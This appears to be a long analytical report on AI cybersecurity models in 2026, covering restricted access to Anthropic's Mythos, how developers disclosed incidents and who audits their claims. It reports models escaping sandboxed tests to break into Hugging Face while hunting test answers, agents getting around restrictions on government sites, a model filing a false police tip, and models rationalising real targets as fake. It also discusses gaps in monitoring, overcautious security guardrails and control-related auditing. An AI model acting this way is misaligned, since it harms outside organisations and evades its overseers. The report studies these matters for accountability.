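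Software makers often run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were no more likely to stop work.

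The estimated fall of 57 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 80 per cent, and some of the decline may have begun in 2025. The fall is small in absolute terms, because the typical researcher reports very few flaws. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the selected firms' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw reported per researcher every two years.

Outsiders as a whole actually reported far more flaws to these firms.

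| Who found the flaw | Flaws per selected firm per month, before | After | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 4 | 32 | 32% |
| Outsiders | 18 | 54 | 42% |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 | 26% |

Most of the extra outside reports came from people who had not been credited with any in 2024. Some of these outsiders may have had access to Mythos Preview because they worked for other Glasswing members, including Anthropic. But reports from individuals with no known employer also tripled, and many of these people probably used AI models that anyone can buy. If so, Mythos Preview accounts for less of the overall rise than the headline estimate suggests.

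### What the study cannot separate

Anthropic gave the selected firms a better model and free use of it at the same time, so the rise could reflect more searching as well as a better model, as with Epoch AI's counts of published flaws.

Mosk could partly separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February but Chinese firms could not use. Allowing for Opus 4.6 cut the increase linked to Mythos Preview from about 120 per cent to about 63 per cent. A separate rise of about 57 per cent began in February, but it may include some of Mythos Preview's effect because launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

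The records also include only the flaws that firms published, not all the flaws they found. Companies sometimes quietly fix flaws that their own staff discover, so a selected firm that began to publish more of these would seem to have become better at finding them. The typical delay between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. This suggests that firms were not just clearing a backlog, but it does not rule out a change in what they chose to publish. But thousands of unpublished flaws in partners' software would make the true increase in discovery larger than the estimate.

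The other difficulty is that Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers, which have big security teams and could also use other developers' models. Google's monthly count of published flaws rose from 70 before the launch to 671 between June and September, while CrowdStrike published almost none throughout. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 to 719, a larger rise than at any of the 13 firms. It may have joined in June or used something else. An average for these companies is a poor guide to what a hospital with two IT staff could do with the same model.

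### Was the head start worth it?

The case for restricting access is that defenders need time. Anthropic said in August that Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" before similar models reached attackers or the public. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found this convincing from the start and titled his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

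The length of that window depends on who the attackers are. By 7 May OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a model that one source considered roughly equal to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Criminals who relied on downloadable models were further behind. Mosk cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

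Mosk's results support giving software makers a strong model, but they do not show that Anthropic was right to withhold it from everyone else. The study compares firms that had access with firms that did not, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. Attackers might have done serious damage, or thousands of other defenders might have fixed more flaws.

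Glasswing also benefited a wider group than the firm in Kannan and Telang's model, which protected only its subscribers. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safer, including those with no connection to Anthropic.

Critics say the same programme strengthened companies that were already powerful. ABI Research, which sells market analysis, argued that giving access only to software and security giants would add to their advantage over smaller rivals. This seems likely for security vendors, since a vendor with access could use Mythos to improve its products while a competitor without access could not. Mosk did not measure sales or market shares, so the size of the effect is unknown.

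Customers can also become dependent on the model. In June the government's order cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public model with stricter limits on security work. Anthropic apologised for the disruption and later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations, according to the notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A defender that had built its work around Mythos 5 could do little but wait. A developer could cause similar disruption by changing its prices or policies.

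Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised a letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Moussouris, who founded Luta Security, also asked the government to restore access, including within Glasswing. Her firm's business is handling reports of security flaws, so it may gain when defenders find more of them.

### The complaints of researchers without access

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) argued that 50 companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. Specialists in medical devices or industrial controls might find dangerous flaws that neither Anthropic nor a large software company would know how to look for. They called for funded access for academics and civil society, and objected to one private company deciding whose systems to defend first.

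Mosk's findings address part of this complaint. Established researchers moved to code outside Glasswing, so some neglected software probably received more attention, although the researchers had to search it without the best model.

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted or invited about 200 organisations. It said it had limited access because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

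When Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, its limits on security work were so strict that they became a joke among specialists, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* also reported that vetting and safeguards were hindering legitimate work. Some of the people complaining sell security testing, but a flaw is still harder to fix when a tool won't test it.

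Exclusion also made Anthropic's claims harder to check, because a developer that chooses who may use a model also chooses most of the people who can dispute its findings. The Next Web reported in June that Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said the importance of Mythos was hard to judge without more hands-on testing. The AI Security Institute had tested the model by then, but most academics had to rely on results from Anthropic, its partners and a few approved testers.

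The October rules help some of these researchers. Individuals, including bug bounty hunters, can apply for the lowest level of access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. That level lets them check whether a flaw is real, but developing exploits requires the middle level, which is open only to organisations. The evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance came mostly from building exploits, so an independent researcher still cannot use the programme to test that claim fully.

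## When do developers say too little about what their models did?

When a model attacks a real organisation during a test, the developer often has the only full record of what happened, and publishing it could drive customers away. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their models had acted on outside systems without permission.

### Who found out, and when

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
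|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | Break-in on 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic: three incidents in Irregular's tests | April or later | 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth incident in the same firm's tests | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
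| OpenAI and Meta: incidents in Irregular's tests | May | By late July | Unclear | By the end of August |
| Google: incidents in Irregular's tests | May | By late July | Unclear | 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents on US government websites | Summer | Later, during a review of earlier incidents | Unclear | 25 September |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | 18 July | Unclear | 7 October | 9 October |

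OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with the usual safeguards turned off, when the models got out of a supposedly sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI concluded that the models had been looking for the answers to the test.

Developers pay the firm Irregular to test their models. The models in its tests were told they had no internet access, but a mistake had left the test systems connected. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular regards the incidents at all four companies as a single issue. Irregular dates the incidents to May and says it told the developers in late July. Anthropic gives dates going back to January and says it found its first three incidents itself, then told Irregular. These accounts of who warned whom could both be right if Anthropic's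 message led Irregular to check its other clients' tests.

Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on what OpenAI's agents did on the government websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI confirmed the Commerce and SEC episodes but said that none of the three was a breach. Researchers at the AI firm Transluce said the agents had tried and failed to break into the Education Department's website, and OpenAI was still investigating that case.

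Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip after Anthropic asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, offering information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

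### Most of the known delay came before discovery

Developers can report only the incidents they notice, and they decide how hard to look. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The earliest of these records had been available since April.

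Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. For most, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards, as it acknowledged in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to catch rare events. If a company reviews a random tenth of its runs, the chance of including at least one of six bad runs is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

With a sample of one run in a hundred, the chance is about 6 per cent.

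Anthropic missed an incident even in its fuller search. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, it found a set that it had overlooked in its first search. These records contained the January incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

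The search tools may also be unreliable. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI calling the AI tools used to review the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable". Chan is unlikely to be hostile to the developers, since he recently wrote a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder.

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack:

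- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on duty traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took it offline and tightened the rules.
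- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI conceded in August that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its first statement, on 21 July, mentioned none of them and said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before the statement. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The omission may not have been deliberate, because the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the earlier warnings were.

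OpenAI dealt with one part of the earlier incident quickly. On 6 July, a day after finding the compromised server, it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. Security staff have a familiar procedure for reporting a flaw in somebody else's product, but developers have no equally settled custom for when to report that their own model has attacked something.

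### What happened once developers knew

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. That was fast, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Anthropic's report of 30 July is stronger evidence of candour. Anthropic published it six days after finding the intrusions, and the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed them.

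Google's incidents became public about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. Google might have been protecting the companies its model had broken into, though Anthropic published without naming anyone. A continuing investigation could explain some of the wait. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which sells nothing, took up to five weeks to report, on 4 August, that Claude Mythos 5 had acted without permission in one of the institute's July tests. Google may also have wanted to avoid commercial embarrassment, since it was launching new security products that summer, but there is no public evidence that this caused the delay.

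In the case of the government websites, outsiders reported at least part of what happened before OpenAI did. Earlier in September, independent researchers had reported that agents apparently built by OpenAI had got around restrictions on an FBI statistics site. Sam Altman acknowledged that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. Without the date on which OpenAI found each episode, outsiders cannot tell whether it was slow to investigate or waited to disclose what it had found.

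The date Anthropic found the problem is also missing for the false tip. Philadelphia police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it, and called the delay unacceptable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) presents this as a delay in reporting. But if Anthropic found the tip in early October, nearly all the delay was in detection. The criticism is much more serious if Anthropic found it in August.

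### Partial accounts

A developer can publish quickly and still leave out a great deal. In late July, Hugging Face released a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published the full report five weeks after its first statement.

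Early accounts are often incomplete for innocent reasons. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the public account of the attack changed because the evidence changed, and that Hugging Face was right to leave questions open in its first notice. OpenAI also disclosed more as it investigated. By 28 July it had found that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack.

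OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber before the investigation into the attack was finished, 16 days before the full report came out. Another GPT-5.6 model had taken part in the attack, so the first customers chose a security product without information that might have affected their decision.

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents became less flattering over time. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the fault lay more in the test setup than in the model's behaviour. A month later it added two alignment problems. The models had explained away signs that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers altered the record to make it clearer that the target was real.

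Investigators who keep looking usually find more incidents, so a rising count is weak evidence of bias. A revised explanation can be more or less favourable to the developer, and Anthropic's was less favourable, as one would expect if its first account had been self-serving. But this is only one case, so the evidence is weak, and Anthropic corrected itself within six weeks.

Lawyers may have affected what OpenAI published. OpenAI worked with outside counsel and with experts hired to assist counsel, including the security company CrowdStrike. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers because this can help keep findings confidential in a later lawsuit. There is no public sign that lawyers delayed OpenAI's report. CrowdStrike also checked OpenAI's key findings, but it was not fully independent because it is a business partner of OpenAI.

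Protecting victims explains missing details better than it explains missing dates. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved from its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also left out the date it found each case, which it could have given without exposing anyone.

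### Can an incident report be an advertisement?

Some critics suspected OpenAI of saying too much. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, accused the company of using a frightening story to manipulate public opinion. Wilkins cited John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who compared the Hugging Face statement with OpenAI's 2019 warning that its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Thickstun argued that investors take such warnings as proof of power. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI later in 2019, but this does not show that the warning attracted the money.

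The attack was real. Hugging Face detected it independently and announced it before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Hugging Face later received access to OpenAI's restricted security models, but that cannot have influenced its announcement.

There is better evidence that OpenAI's account also worked as marketing. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and a model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and encouraged defenders to apply for access to its security models. In the August report, it predicted similar attacks on businesses soon and recommended "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". Eight days later it announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, according to the list of posts on its *Security* page.

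However, any promotional benefit from the incident came with setbacks for OpenAI. The company stopped all work on the research model mainly responsible and restricted its own research systems. Within a week, it also said that it had never intended to release that model, which made the story less useful for promoting a product. OpenAI also revealed that its staff had let a suspicious test continue, which a company concerned only with its image would be unlikely to do.

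OpenAI could make its models look impressive while playing down its own responsibility. It called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, but blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The headline of its July statement said that OpenAI and Hugging Face had partnered "to address security incident during model evaluation", and readers learned that OpenAI's models were the attackers only if they read past it.

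Anthropic's July report did much less to advertise Claude's skill. The company said its models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex flaws. But it also listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of them favourable to Anthropic. Publishing after a competitor's worse news probably made the disclosure less damaging.

### Why a high risk rating is expensive

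The stricter the requirements a safety framework attaches to a high rating, the more reason a developer has to understate a model's abilities. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model. An internal safety group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders, who are also responsible for the company's revenue, can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

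eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing needed during development at 20 per cent and expected slower releases. If a model would otherwise need $1 billion of computing, the safeguards would add $200 million before it had earned anything.

An attack on a real company is evidence about a model's capabilities, so it can affect the model's rating. A developer therefore has a reason to attribute an incident to a badly configured test rather than to the model's skill. OpenAI said it would review the Hugging Face findings under its framework and later admitted that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, which suggests that it resisted this incentive.

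### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also give a model a high rating and then interpret the resulting duties narrowly. Critics accused OpenAI of this in February, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but chose the rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out. OpenAI said it had activated the associated safeguards, which were meant to obstruct attackers using the model.

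The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, alleged that these safeguards were not enough. It read the framework as also requiring protection in case the model itself acted against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work. The group said that OpenAI had released the model without this protection and might have broken California's AI safety law.

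OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require the extra protection only for models that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, that its internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had obeyed the law.

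The two sides disagreed mainly about what the rule required. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning all along. But it clarified the rule when it had a product ready to release and the stricter reading would have meant more work or a delay. The clarification would have been more convincing if OpenAI had rewritten the rule before it knew which model would benefit. The Hugging Face attack does not settle the disagreement, because it involved different and more capable models.

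In September the Midas Project made a related complaint about OpenAI's Astra models. It alleged that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Both allegations come from the same group, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

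### Successes and failures compared

Developers' reports of what their models achieve differ in several ways from their reports of what went wrong.

| | Flaws found and exploits built | Unintended actions on real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Developers often announce totals months before outsiders can check them | Where the dates are known, publication came between a day and about seven weeks after the developer learned of the incident |
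| Scale | Developers rarely say how many searches found nothing | Anthropic said how many runs it had searched, which made the incidents look rare |
| Names | Developers usually name the software once a patch exists | Most of the organisations affected remain unnamed |
| Explanation | Developers give the model much of the credit | Developers first put much of the blame on the test environment |

Some of these differences have good reasons. Victims may want privacy, and it takes longer to work out why a model misbehaved than to count the flaws it found. But the figures on scale suggest a bias. Anthropic has said in full how many runs it searched, which makes its failures look rare. It has given the number of searches that found nothing only for a few tests, and that number would make its successes look less impressive.

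No study has yet isolated the effect of security sales on what developers publish about successes or failures. Such a study would be hard to do because there are only a few leading developers and the data would omit incidents they never disclosed.

Irregular's faulty tests come closest to allowing a fair comparison, because the same problem affected four developers. Anthropic and Google both sell security products, but Anthropic published within a week of finding its first incidents, while Google's incidents became public about seven weeks after it was warned. Two companies are too few to show whether selling security products slows disclosure, but something else must explain much of the difference between them.

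## Who checks these claims, and what happens if one misleads?

Nobody outside a developer can check everything it publishes about its models, but some claims require much less trust than others. The table ranks the available checks by how much readers must still trust the developer, from least to most.

| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
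| Anyone repeats a published finding | The person checking | The person checking | Nobody | Anyone |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, if the developer supplies the model | Terms mostly unpublished | The institute |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | METR, within the access it gets | Anthropic, within set categories | METR; Anthropic has no veto |
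| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Donors, in METR's case; unclear for the others | Each assessor agrees a scope with OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential information | The assessor, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| Paid testing firms | The developer | The contract, which the developer negotiates | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| Partners' testimonials | The partner, often with free use of the model | The partner | Depends on confidentiality terms | The partner; the developer picks what to quote |

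### Findings that anyone can reproduce

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures prove who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a way to halve the scheme's effective key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

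Cryptographers could check the attack's mathematics themselves, whether or not they trusted Anthropic. HAWK's designers had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in the attack. They withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

In October Anthropic solved an old puzzle about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the world's internet traffic. The US National Security Agency had supplied the "seeds", the numbers used to generate several standard curves, without saying where they came from, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic said that an internal model had traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer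 three years earlier, reproduced the result.

Such a match is very unlikely to be luck, because each seed is 160 bits long. Even if someone tried four billion clock readings with the wrong generator, the chance of hitting a particular seed would be less than one in 10³⁸.

Anthropic said that the HAWK attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. But neither reproducing a result nor matching it to a cryptographic fingerprint published earlier shows how often the model failed or how much an expert helped.

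Outsiders can also test a published argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The case assumed that a person under ordinary oversight could not cause such harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers although no one had concealed anything.

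They worked almost entirely from published material and praised Google for publishing so much. But they found no definition of "severe harm" in the argument and could not tell whether Google had used it when deciding to release the model.

### Government testers

AISI, the UK's testing institute, runs its own tests, but developers take part voluntarily. In *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a written answer of 3 December, the minister Chris Elmore said that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". The institute does not get all of these models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) identified the model as Claude Mythos 5.1 and said that Anthropic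 had never bypassed the institute before.

About five weeks earlier, AISI had reported that Mythos 5 acted without permission in one of the institute's tests. The timing alone does not show that the two events were connected. But an institute that needs a company's consent for its next test has some reason to avoid offending that company, even if it never gives in to the pressure.

The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also relied largely on voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI does not sell security products, but its job includes promoting American AI, so readers have reason to look closely at its methods when it compares American models with Chinese ones. In a 2025 comparison, it found that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than American ones.

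### Assessors inside the companies

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their models. Six of its staff now work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, with roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions within categories set in advance, and that Anthropic decides what falls into them.

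Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* that Anthropic may redact several kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's first pilots with AI companies were covered by confidentiality agreements and gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. Even *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

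METR has also used its right to comment. In March, it reviewed five redactions one by one (METR, 2026). Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR said that one of those four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive.

The new arrangement had its first serious test in November. METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help competitors.

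A committee of the UK Parliament then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Byrne's request is a reasonable compromise, because fear of competitors is a much stronger reason to withhold the evidence from the public than from a committee that can protect it.

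METR is funded by donations. It says it takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier companies' employees, although it uses a large amount of free model access. AISI is one of METR's funders, so the two organisations are not entirely separate checks.

METR depends on developers for access more than for money. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several problems that METR itself disclosed:

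- Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other work.
- One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.
- Criticising redactions might affect METR's access to companies in future.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it was not. Gyges argued that METR was too small, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that METR's social ties to AI companies would probably disqualify a financial auditor. METR has acknowledged those ties and shares a research centre with some AI company staff.

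Gyges is right about authority, but METR's published conclusions have not simply favoured the companies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents.

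OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's embedded assessors. Each publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay past a product launch could matter a great deal. OpenAI deserves some credit for choosing Transluce, which had reported in September that OpenAI's agents tried to break into a government website.

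Like Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, Google gave METR access to its most capable internal models for the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Google does not appear to have announced a standing arrangement like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

These assessors do not yet check the claims used to sell security products. METR's work at Anthropic has covered misaligned models and automated research, but not how many software flaws Claude has found. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A count of flaws is much closer to such a claim. An assessor with access to the reports could check a random sample of a few hundred flaws, which would be enough to show whether a total of ten thousand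 was roughly right.

### Paid testers and partners

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that developers usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract for each outside assessment. Developers can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication, and sometimes do not name the tester. A firm such as Irregular may do excellent work under these terms, but readers usually see only what the developer chooses to quote.

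Anthropic's choice of evaluators shows how hard it is to avoid commercial ties. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude so that Accenture could help its clients use it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it earns money when customers trust Claude.

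Testimonials from partners are the weakest check, because the developer picks which ones to quote, as Anthropic did in May.

### What happened when issuers paid for credit ratings

Brundage and colleagues propose a standard of independence for AI auditors that borrows heavily from finance:

- Lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and everyone involved discloses any financial ties.
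- No single client provides a large part of an audit firm's revenue.
- Audit work stays separate from consulting, and payment never depends on the result.
- People who move between auditors and developers observe a cooling-off period.
- Standard contracts stop developers from shopping around for the most favourable auditor.

Accenture's role would be hard to reconcile with the third of these. METR easily meets the second, the limit on revenue from any one client, because it takes no fees from developers. A commercial auditor would struggle to meet it, because other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent. A firm that worked only for five AI developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20 per cent of its revenue from each one.

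Brundage and colleagues also have an interest here, because several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and more auditing would bring those organisations more work. However, they rate even the best current practice at the lowest of four levels of assurance, and say that auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest, which is not yet feasible.

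Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong without such rules. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging bond issuers instead. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could then take its business to another.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt divided into slices of different risk. They compared the AAA ratings that one leading agency gave the safest slices with the results of the agency's own model. The agency had often adjusted the results upwards, and the deals with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated deals met only the agency's standard for AA, one grade lower. After allowing for both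 problems, the average AAA slice had the protection of a BBB slice, several grades lower still.

That study does not prove that issuers' payments were to blame, since an agency may have trusted its own judgement too much. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) provides better evidence on payment. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did so for corporate bonds in 1974. Between those dates, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose, mainly for the bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest.

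Bond ratings are also easier to check than many claims about AI, because a borrower eventually repays or defaults. If payment affected even those ratings, we would expect it to have at least as much effect when an AI developer pays someone to judge its model. Public funding could reduce the problem. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

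### Laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest US law to a ban on misleading capability claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

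The ban covers exaggeration as well as reassurance, but only about catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A developer that reported twice as many software flaws as it had found would probably not be making a statement about catastrophic risk.

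SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. An incident usually qualifies only if it involves death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. The false tip to Philadelphia police would almost certainly not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because the models broke out of a supposedly sealed test but hurt nobody.

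The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A finding that it had misled the public would probably cost the company more than the fine, particularly while it was selling shares.

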